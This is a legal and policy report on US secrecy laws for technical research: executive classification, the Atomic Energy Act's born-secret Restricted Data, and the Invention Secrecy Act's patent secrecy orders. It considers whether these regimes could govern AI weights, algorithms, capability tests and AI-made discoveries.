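# Secrecy laws for technical research and whether they could govern advanced AI

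## What it means to make research secret by law

Secrecy laws for research forbid people to disclose certain technical knowledge. In the United States they cover subjects including weapon designs, codes and intelligence methods. Most concern knowledge that the government produced or paid for, but a few bind private inventors and scientists who have never worked for the government. As artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable, some people have asked whether such laws could govern it too. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), for instance, uses the law on nuclear secrets as a precedent for classifying AI research, or making it officially secret.

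### The ordinary rule

In the United States, a chemist at a university or an engineer at a software company can normally publish a technical result without asking the government. The result is secret only if a particular law makes it so. The main instrument for this is the executive order, a directive that the President issues to the executive branch without a vote in Congress. Lauren Harper points out in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) that executive orders govern classification almost exclusively, with nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception.

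The order in question is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under it, an official may classify information only if four conditions all hold:

1. The official has "original classification authority", a written power to declare information secret in the first instance.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. These include weapons systems, cryptology, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".
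4. The official determines that one could reasonably expect unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The level of classification depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified. An official who does classify it must set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. The default term is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, with longer terms for a few matters such as the identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

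The second condition, that the US government owns, produces or controls the information, matters most for AI. It appears both among the order's four conditions and in its definition of "information", so a private company's unpublished result does not even count as information under the order. This report uses the term "executive classification" for secrecy that a US official imposes on government information of this kind.

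The order does not define "control", and a determined administration might try to stretch the word. The closest guidance is the definition of government records, which includes papers held by a contractor or grantee if the contract or grant puts them under an agency's control. This suggests that control comes from an agreement, and the word would have to be stretched a long way to cover research that a company did on its own account.

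Original classification decisions are fairly rare. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports 58,501 of them in 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, against 49 million derivative decisions, or over 800 for every original one. In a derivative decision, somebody carries an existing secret over into a new document or follows a classification guide, a written list of the points about a subject that must stay secret. A researcher inside a secret program will therefore seldom meet an official who is deciding whether a particular result should be secret, because much more often the guide already covers it.

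One clause of the Obama administration's order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". The order does not define basic research, so it is unclear whether, for example, a study of why large neural networks learn as they do is basic science or engineering. Officials may still classify basic research if it is clearly related to national security and meets the four conditions. Scientists cannot sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no rights that private parties can enforce in court. There is an internal procedure for challenging a classification, but it is open only to people who already have authorized access to the information. A privately funded AI researcher is protected mainly by the ownership condition.

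All this was still the law in the second half of 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, cited the order as its authority in an August 17 notice about appeals (ISOO, 2026). ISOO's accompanying statement, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, names the order as the source of the rules for all three levels of secrecy. ISOO's list of notices runs to November 4, 2026 and has no entry announcing an amendment or a successor to the order. Only one title on the list mentions AI, and that notice, from March, is about the responsible use of classified information with AI systems, not about making AI research secret.

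### Three questions to ask of any secrecy law

The executive order is one of several secrecy regimes. The word "classified" can mislead because these regimes differ so much in what they cover, when secrecy takes effect, and whom they bind.

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company discovers a way to train models at half the usual cost. The executive order would not make the discovery secret, because the government does not control it. Restricted Data is the category of nuclear information that US law treats as secret until someone declassifies it. If Congress had passed a similar law for AI, the discovery would be "born secret", meaning secret from the moment the engineer had the idea, and the engineer could break the law by explaining it to a colleague. Under the patent laws, secrecy could begin only after the company had filed a patent application and the government had responded with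 a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. Under the export rules, if the technique were on the list of controlled technology, the engineer might be free to tell an American colleague but need a license to tell a Chinese colleague in the same room. Lawyers call telling the Chinese colleague a deemed export.

When research becomes secret only after an official decides it should, someone in government has to consider the particular case, and the researcher knows that a decision has been made. Other rules make information secret from the moment it is created, without any such decision. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the reason for this approach is that a new piece of nuclear information might matter so much to national security that it needs immediate and absolute control. However, researchers must then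 work out for themselves whether they have just created something illegal to share.

The executive order allows sanctions against government officers and employees, and against the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. The sanctions it names are mostly ones an employer would impose, such as reprimand, suspension without pay, removal or loss of access. They do not apply to independent researchers with no such tie to the government, though criminal statutes such as the Espionage Act of 1917 can apply to some outsiders who pass on defense secrets.

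### State secrets, trade secrets and bans

AI companies already keep a lot of information secret, but trade secrecy differs from classification in who decides whether to disclose. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is, roughly, information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue a person who steals it, but not a rival who works out the same thing independently. The owner may also disclose it at any time, as Meta did in 2023 when it released Llama 2, a language model that other firms would have kept on their own servers. With a state secret, the government makes that decision, and the people who made the discovery cannot waive the secrecy even if they all want to publish.

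Legal secrecy and company secrecy can overlap in practice, because a state may help guard what a company wants to hide. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a presidential memo from June that directs agencies to protect frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries. Protecting a company's property in this way does not by itself take away the company's freedom to publish.

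A ban on research is something else again. A secrecy law restricts telling, while a ban restricts doing. Even the nuclear statute, severe as it is, falls on the first side of that line: as Quist notes, it does not forbid a private person to generate Restricted Data, only to communicate the data to people without authorization. (This can have odd results. A person could originate such data and then have no right to possess them, for want of a security clearance.)

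Mark and Scher make the same distinction for AI. Their first tool is "approval regulation", under which a developer would need government permission to train a powerful model, to release it, or to let outside customers use it over the internet. They compare this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an aircraft design before anyone may manufacture it. Their second tool is the classification of research findings, which scientists could publish only once the government had declassified them. They want both, which makes sense because a company subject only to a secrecy law could go on building dangerous systems in secret, while a licensing law alone would let its scientists publish their methods for anyone beyond the licensing agency's reach.

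Federal policy currently includes no general licensing scheme for AI models. The section on frontier models in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, calls for voluntary cooperation from developers. It also specifies that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing or releasing new models.

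### What there is to keep secret in AI

"AI research" is a vague term to use in a secrecy law, because such research produces at least four different things, which leak in different ways and belong to different people.

The most tangible thing a secrecy law could cover is the model itself. Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous quantity of numbers until the system performs well. The resulting file of numbers is called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file and has the hardware to run it can use the model without paying for the training. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its GPT-6 models but keeps the weights to itself.

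Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are harder to keep secret because people can carry them in their heads. The standard example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 in a paper of a few pages. Mark and Scher liken algorithmic advances to nuclear science and computer chips to fissile material.

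Capability tests show what a model can do, such as break into a network or guide a novice through dangerous chemistry. The government has already chosen secrecy here. The June order, as printed in the Federal Register, calls for a classified process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

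The White House finished the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or say whether they took part. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* objects that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that using them for AI does not inspire confidence. But it grants that the reviews may give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

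Test makers can withhold part of a test to keep its scores accurate, rather than for national security. Scale AI worked with a federal AI center to make DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale published the overall scores, in which models were right about half the time and the best was right about 67% of the time. Scale withheld the test data because a model that has seen the questions in training will score well without being any more capable. The classified cyber tests, by contrast, concern capabilities that a government might want to hide from an enemy.

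Whether the government can classify a test result also depends on who ran the test. A company that finds its own model can break into well-defended networks owns that finding and may publish it. If a government laboratory gets the same result from the same test, an official may be able to classify it as Secret, because the government produced the information.

The fourth output differs from the others because it consists of discoveries that AI makes in other fields. If a model finds a new way to synthesize a compound, the result is a chemistry finding, and any danger comes from the compound. CBS News mentions a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described shutting down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. A law that made every algorithmic insight secret would not cover findings in chemistry or biology.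 A secrecy law for a particular subject might, however, apply to a result whether a person or a machine had found it.

### Why the ordinary rule mostly misses AI

Private companies do most frontier AI research, using private money. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the US Army managed the work, so the government's claim to the resulting secrets was hardly in doubt. Semafor's columnist says the private sector studies and knows far more about AI safety than the government does, and treats the new reviews as a way for the government to learn what is coming. Under the terms of those reviews, when a developer lends the government a model, the government takes on duties of confidentiality and nondisclosure to protect the company's intellectual property.

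Some private AI work does fall under executive classification. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, signed agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks; ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* lists OpenAI, Google and Oracle among them. What a company produces for the government under such an agreement can be classified in the ordinary way. A contractor that produces something it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. But if the company had already trained a general-purpose model for the public at its own expense, selling the Pentagon a copy seems unlikely to turn the original, or the know-how behind it, into government information.

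A President could formally remove the ownership condition. The Obama administration's order revoked one from 1995, and a later President could revoke it in turn. It is much less clear that the new text would bind a company with no government contract, because an executive order is primarily an instruction to the President's own subordinates. Mark and Scher conclude that agencies would need new legislation from Congress before they could run either a licensing or a classification scheme for AI. Congress passed such legislation for nuclear energy in 1946.

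## Nuclear information that is secret from the moment it is created

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. It moved the wartime bomb project from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and it made a whole field of knowledge secret no matter who worked it out. A new Act replaced it in 1954 and, with amendments, is still in force. When Quist wrote the history of these controls, no other US statute had set up a program to restrict the spread of information.

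### What counts as Restricted Data

The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 was milder than the eventual Act. It restricted only technical information related to basic science and left the science itself free. But one witness told the Senate committee that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and Congress eventually abandoned the distinction. Its members also doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough to protect atomic secrets, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada in early 1946 worried them further. In *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein dates the strict secrecy provision to April 1946, when the bill was in committee.

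In the 1954 version, Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The 1946 definition was almost the same but did not mention weapon design by name.

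The words "all data" put no limit on who produced the data, or where. The exception lets officials remove data from the category, but data enters it without any official action, so a new fact about weapon design is born secret. Quist quotes a former classification officer who thought the phrase gave people in that profession "unanswerable authority".

Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021) concludes that the drafters do not seem to have foreseen this reading. The one-way exception was meant to restrain officials. Critics feared that officials would keep enlarging what counted as secret, and McMahon replied that the Commission's power to release data could only reduce the scope of the crime. The clause may therefore have produced, half by accident, the most sweeping secrecy rule in American law. If that is right, the usual rationale, that a new nuclear discovery might need absolute control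 at once, looks more like a later justification than the reason Congress acted. The words Congress enacted are law whatever it expected of them, but this history weakens any claim that Congress deliberated about private ideas and decided to make them secret from birth.

The rule also had little effect on private people at first, because there was hardly any private nuclear research. As Quist explains, under the 1946 Act the government controlled everything from uranium mining to finished weapons and owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country. The 1954 Act opened power reactor construction to industry, so a company could now realistically produce Restricted Data of its own.

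### How data leaves the category

Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". This test was hard to pass because almost any disclosure might help an adversary a little. The 1954 Act instead allows release if publication would not create "undue risk", so officials can weigh a small danger against a large benefit. The U.S. Code still assigns this decision to "the Commission", but Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, and the Department of Energy now makes it.

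The department must continuously review Restricted Data but has no deadline for releasing it. Unlike information classified under the executive order, Restricted Data stays secret unless someone decides to declassify it, and the department's rules prohibit automatic declassification of documents that contain it.

If the Energy and Defense Departments agree that certain data mainly concern the military use of weapons, they can move the data out of this category and into one called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, the data are still classified, but military personnel can see them with an ordinary military clearance. A similar category exists for intelligence about foreign nuclear programs.

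For decades these transfers were permanent. FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* describes a 2011 letter in which Energy Secretary Steven Chu told Congress that some sensitive design information had ended up in the less protected category and that the department had no power to move it back. Congress granted that power in January 2013. It applies only to information that is already classified, so officials cannot use it to make public information secret again.

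The department's rules are less strict than the statute. Under the part of the Code of Federal Regulations headed *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the department classifies new information as Restricted Data only if it fits the definition and its unauthorized release is reasonably likely to cause undue risk. Congress wrote the risk test for declassifying information, but the department also applies it before classifying. The director of the Office of Classification considers, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or a hostile state, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, the director cannot classify the information. The rules presume that basic science, including mathematics and physics, is unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data.

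Being born secret still has an effect under these rules because, according to the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director rules on it.

### When sharing it is a crime

The penalties are severe, but they depend heavily on the speaker's state of mind and ties to the government. The main offenses in the U.S. Code are these:

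| Offense | Who can commit it | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
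| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors and licensees, and the employees of contractors and licensees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |

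Until 1969 a person who communicated or acquired the data with intent to injure the country could face the death penalty.

Suppose a physicist with no government ties works out something new about nuclear weapons and explains it to a trusted colleague who has no clearance. The information is Restricted Data, but the physicist has probably not committed a crime, because they neither intend the data to help a foreign nation nor have reason to think it will. A physicist who had once worked for a defense contractor would be in a worse position, because the offense in the last row of the table, which carries only a fine, doesn't require any intent or reason to expect harm.

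The "reason to believe" standard is still fairly easy to meet if the physicist publishes. A prosecutor does not have to show that the physicist wanted a foreign nation to benefit. The advantage also does not have to come at America's expense, because the statute covers an advantage to "any foreign nation", which on a literal reading includes allies.

Another provision of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who is about to violate the Act or a rule made under it. Such an order against a publication is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published. The government used this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine with an article on the hydrogen bomb. Quist describes the case as the government's only lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. An injunction still depends on a threatened violation,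 so the speaker's state of mind ought to matter here too, although a judge has to assess it before any disclosure.

### Patents on nuclear inventions

A patent rewards an inventor for publishing an invention, so it is a poor fit for knowledge that the government wants to hide. The Atomic Energy Act therefore has its own patent rules. According to the U.S. Code, nobody can patent an invention that is useful only for applying nuclear material or atomic energy in a weapon. Congress revoked existing patents of this kind and promised their owners just compensation.

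An inventor can patent something with both military and civilian uses, but the patent gives no rights over its use in atomic weapons. For example, the owner of a patent on a new alloy could charge a reactor builder for using it but could not charge the weapons program.

Anyone who invents something useful in producing or using nuclear material must also describe it fully to the government within 180 days of realizing it has such a use, unless they have applied for a patent by then. This applies to civilian inventions as well as weapons. The patent office must notify the department of any application that discloses such an invention. The department keeps the reports and applications confidential, so an inventor's trade secrets do not automatically pass to competitors.

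The promise of just compensation covers only people who lost a patent. Someone who invents a weapon component today cannot get a patent, but can apply for an award, which the government may grant or refuse. Under the U.S. Code, the decision depends on factors including how novel and important the invention is, how much federal money went into it, and whether anyone has used it. Applicants have six years to claim. A separate kind of award exists for especially meritorious contributions to atomic energy. In 1969, President Nixon let the Commission make up to five of these awards a year without presidential approval, each for no more than $5,000, which is much less than a successful patent can earn.

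Another rule seems particularly hard on outsiders. An inventor normally cannot patent what others already knew or used, and in the nuclear field this holds even if the earlier knowledge was secret within the government's program. An independent inventor could spend years on a problem and be denied a patent because of earlier work that the law had barred them from seeing.

The patent section of the 1946 Act, reprinted in *New Laws* (1946), also ruled out patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material. *Incentives & Awards*, a later account, reports that the Act limited patents with research uses in atomic energy and that Congress dropped this limit in 1954. The looser rules suited the new policy, since few companies would have invested in a field where they could not own their inventions.

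### Data that private people create

The government has seldom had to enforce the born-secret rule against private people, because they have usually done what it asked. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and all four stopped. Quist's examples show that the rule can work without a trial, but not how well it would work against a determined opponent or thousands of researchers who had never heard of it.

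The secrecy rules for isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment, are unusual. Under procedures from 1967 and 1972 that Quist describes, researchers could work openly on methods other than gas centrifuges and the older technique of gaseous diffusion. A method became secret once it showed "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of nuclear material. Quist remarks that this information becomes classified at "adolescence". This approach leaves a lot of harmless research open, but a researcher can start a project openly and have the results become secret because the project succeeds.

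Something like this happened to SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing it in 1992, and in 1996 the American firm USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of it. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) identifies the process and its owners but not the classified parts. According to Secrecy News (2001), a department official called the decision "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest it. Although this was the first classification of private data under new rules, it therefore did not test the government's power.

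Those rules date from 1998. Secrecy News reports that public interest groups had criticized the idea of privately generated Restricted Data, and that the department responded by limiting who could classify it. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify such information, personally and in writing. The department must announce each decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, but need not give any details. The current rules keep these provisions.

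This procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that data are born secret. If private data are Restricted Data from the moment of discovery, the Secretary's signature adds nothing. But if the signature makes them secret, they are not born secret, and the department has quietly adopted a system closer to the one in the executive order. A private researcher would surely argue for the second reading. It is safer to assume that both apply. The Secretary's decision settles the status of the data, but the department cannot use a regulation to repeal a definition that Congress wrote.

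The protection could also expire. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) set these rules, known as Part 1045, to expire five years after July 13, 2026 unless the department extends them. The measure was due to take effect on July 13, 2026 if the department received no significant objections. The online Code of Federal Regulations recorded a change to Part 1045 in the two weeks up to that date, which suggests the measure took effect. If the rules expired, private researchers would no longer be protected by the requirement for a written decision at the top of the department, but the statutory definition and the criminal penalties would remain.

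In the best-known private case, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post for a technology policy center at Princeton, Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. They name no order or official, so their claim should be treated as unconfirmed. It also fits the Act poorly, because any Restricted Data in the paper would have been secret from the moment Phillips wrote it, without the government classifying it. An official could only have told him that the paper fell within the definition of Restricted Data.

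### Whether an AI model can be born secret

The Act applies to AI only through the nuclear information a model can provide. A better method for training language models is not data about nuclear weapons or nuclear material, so it cannot be Restricted Data however powerful the resulting models are. But a model trained on most of the public literature on physics and engineering might be able to do what Phillips did, and do it for anyone who asks.

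Zhang and Henderson think the Act may well apply to such a model. They reason that a model that assembles bomb-making instructions from public sources may be communicating Restricted Data, because the government argued in the *Progressive* case that a new combination of public facts could be Restricted Data. They also think an open model, one whose weights anybody can download, may itself have been born secret if training embedded nuclear information that the public can retrieve from it. Perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would be secret. With a closed model, whose weights stay on the company's servers, filters can block dangerous answers, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the outputs might then be secret.

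The department's definitions give some support to the argument about weights. "Classified matter" includes anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, and a file of weights that produces a secret design on request plausibly reveals it. On this view the weights are like a document that contains the secret, which makes the contrast between open and closed models doubtful. A classified document is still classified when it is locked in a safe. If a model's weights reveal Restricted Data, they do so whether or not the company puts a filter between the model and its users, and its uncleared engineers have been handling classified matter all along. The filter can prevent communication, which is the part that the criminal law punishes.

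Classifying only some of a model's weights would also be difficult in practice. A model does not store facts about each subject in separate weights, and nobody can reliably remove one subject without affecting how the rest of the model works. If the weights are classified, the classification will probably cover the whole file.

Zhang and Henderson are less convincing when they say there is a high chance that a model will be "held liable" for nuclear information drawn from public sources. A model is not a person and cannot commit the offense, so the defendant would have to be the company or the user. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant had the required state of mind and that the output was secret to begin with. Much of what a model can repeat about nuclear weapons is already public, and under the department's rules, officials should consider whether information is so widely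 known that classifying it would make the classification system less credible.

On intent, Zhang and Henderson point out that developers have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their own models. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that frontier models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the article. By analogy, a developer that has warned of the danger would find it hard to deny that it had reason to believe in it.

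This inference from a general risk to a specific belief is too quick. The statute requires reason to believe that "such data" *will* be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A company that thinks models in general might become dangerous in a few years does not have that belief about any particular data. That changes if the company tests a model, finds that it produces a real and secret weapon design, and publishes the weights anyway, knowing that any foreign government could download them. The intent requirement therefore protects careless developers better than careful ones, which is awkward for a law meant to prevent the spread of weapons.

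Companies with government contracts have less protection. Under the U.S. Code, contractors and their employees need only knowingly communicate data with reason to believe that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorized to commit an offense. The wording does not limit the offense to data received from the government. Several leading AI developers now work for the Pentagon, so on a literal reading this stricter rule covers them even for models they built at their own expense. The fine is too small to deter them, but a threatened violation could give the Attorney General grounds to seek an injunction before a release. This is probably the Act's most useful power over open models, because no court can recall weights that people have already copied.

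All of this depends on somebody knowing whether an output is Restricted Data. An AI company usually cannot tell, but officials with access to the real secrets can. So Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and give developers guidance on testing. They note that private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large laboratories but not for smaller ones. They also wonder whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

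Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had been working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons stockpile, to assess its models for nuclear risks. Together they built a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, which was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The classifier lets officials share their judgment about what is dangerous without revealing the secrets behind it. It works only while the company controls access to the model, since anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the classifier.

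## How a patent application becomes secret

Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, which covers one subject and binds even people who never contact the government, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every subject but applies only when somebody files for a patent. Officials had frozen patent applications during both world wars under temporary laws. Congress made this power permanent when the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, which would have released the inventions still under wartime orders (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

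### From filing to secrecy order

An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the government then publishes the description. Suppose an engineer with no government funding applies to patent software that picks out stealth aircraft in noisy radar data. Someone at the patent office will check whether the application might affect national security. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* reports that 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this as a side duty and spend little more than two minutes on each application. These figures are plausible, though they come from a court filing in which the examiners' union wanted to show that security is a minor part of the office's work. At two minutes each, screening 600,000 applications a year would take 20,000 hours, or about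 800 hours per screener.

The screeners work from a list of sensitive technologies, and the current version is classified. Nestor describes a version from 1971 that includes chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. The government has also released a 2009 version, but blacked out nearly everything except the headings, which match those of 1971 and include "Computers". The engineer therefore has no good way to find out beforehand whether the radar software will attract the screeners' attention. Nestor thinks the government could publish more, since Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few redactions.

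If the screener flags the application, the office shows it to the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and any other agency that the President has named as a defense agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, this step requires only that the Commissioner of Patents think publication "might" be detrimental to national security. A secrecy order requires one of the agencies to conclude that publication "would be" detrimental, and the Commissioner must then issue the order. If the government has a property interest in the invention, a finding that publication "might" be detrimental is enough for an order.

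A finding that publication would be "detrimental" is easy to make and hard to dispute, for three reasons. The Act does not define the word. Unlike an official acting under the executive order on classification, an agency does not have to identify the damage it expects. It also does not have to weigh that damage against the benefits of publication, which the Energy Department can do when it decides whether to release nuclear data.

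The review itself should seldom delay publication. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the patent office cannot publish an application under review until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later, but it normally waits 18 months before publishing an application.

### What an order forbids

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes the three types of secrecy order that the patent office issues. A Type 1 order lets the owner make fairly wide use of the technical data and apply for patents in certain countries, but forbids disclosures that would be unlawful exports. A Type 2 order covers applications that contain classified data and requires the owner to handle them like any other classified material. A Type 3 order is the general order, used for cases that the other two do not fit.

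Whichever type of order the engineer receives, they may not publish the invention or disclose material information about it without permission. The encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* quotes a typical order, which forbids disclosure to anyone who did not already know of the invention, even an employee. According to the U.S. Code, a person who knows of the order and willfully breaks it faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The patent office can also declare the application abandoned, and the owner then forfeits all claims against the government over the invention.

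The Act penalizes disclosing an invention but doesn't prohibit using it. This hardly helps the maker of a new antenna, since any customer could take the antenna apart and see how it works. A company that can use its invention privately loses much less from secrecy.

The engineer can petition the patent office to lift the order, but the office forwards the petition to the defense agency responsible. If the petition is denied, the engineer can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. An order is difficult to argue against without knowing the reason for it, and few people try. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit a disclosure. Meanwhile, an examiner continues to assess the application. If the software qualifies for a patent, the office notifies the engineer but withholds the patent.

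An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times if it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or a declared national emergency, the Act extends orders without yearly renewal. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950, so yearly renewals did not really begin until 1979.

Inventors cannot legally avoid the secrecy review by filing abroad first. For an invention made in the United States, the inventor needs a license to apply for a foreign patent before applying for an American one or in the six months afterward. The American application counts as a request for this license, so most inventors get it without asking. An inventor who files abroad without a license generally loses the right to a US patent, and one who does so willfully faces the same maximum penalty as for breaking a secrecy order. The patent office can forgive an honest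 mistake by granting a license retroactively, and it expects about 144 such requests a year.

### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* compiles the patent office's figures for each fiscal year, which ends on September 30. "John Doe" orders apply to private inventors, like the radar engineer, when the government has no property interest in their work.

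| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,579 | 95 | 36 | 15 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2019 | 5,878 | 88 | 2 | 48 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
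| 2025 (unofficial) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The last row needs caution because neither of its two sources cites where its figures come from. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, gives the total and the John Doe figure for 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since that date, gives the other two figures. The numbers at least fit the official series, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

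Sources give very different figures for new secrecy orders, mostly because they count different things. The examiners' union says there are about 50 a year, which fits 2020 and 2021 but is far too low for 2024. Nestor's figure of 15 a year is the average for John Doe orders alone from 2020 to 2024, and Nestor uses it to calculate that secrecy orders affect less than 0.003% of patent applications. If all 356 new orders from 2024 are counted, the share is about 0.06%. Inventors Digest reports that 43,877 patents fell under secrecy orders in a decade, but that figure must include the same orders again every year, since only about 6,000 are in force at a time.

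The jump in 2024 came from inventions with a government connection. The Navy asked for 168 of the new orders and the Air Force for 113, and no private inventor received one. In 1991, by contrast, private inventors received 506 of the 774 new orders, in fields that included lasers, semiconductors and software. The Act has barely changed since then, so agencies could presumably return to that level without asking Congress.

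Private inventors can receive Type 1 orders, although some accounts treat Type 3 as the order for them. In 2020 there were 21 John Doe orders, which are those given to private inventors, but only 11 new orders of any type other than Type 1, so at least ten of the John Doe orders must have been Type 1. In 2024 the office issued 102 Type 3 orders to the military's inventors and contractors and none to private inventors.

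From 2015 to 2024, the government rescinded only about 24 secrecy orders a year out of an average of roughly 5,900, or one in 240. An agency must make a fresh finding to renew an order each year, but at this rate the review looks close to automatic. Rescission may also come too late to help the inventor much. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent, the patent office said it had no record of one.

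### Compensation

An inventor under a secrecy order has a right to compensation for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. This right seems stronger than the Atomic Energy Act's discretionary awards to people who invent weapon components, but it begins only when the patent office confirms that it would grant the patent if not for the order. An inventor whose idea turns out to be unpatentable therefore gets nothing for the years under the order.

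The inventor can apply for compensation to the agency that asked for the order. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just compensation, and the inventor must win a lawsuit to get the rest. Alternatively, the inventor can wait until the order ends and the patent issues, and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims. People who made the invention while working full time for the government cannot sue.

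Inventors have had little success in claiming compensation. A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". The main difficulty is that courts want evidence of actual loss, such as lost sales, and an inventor who was never allowed to show the invention to customers has no sales to point to. James Constant, whose improvements to radar tracking were under a secrecy order from 1969 to 1971, lost a claim for damages in 1982.

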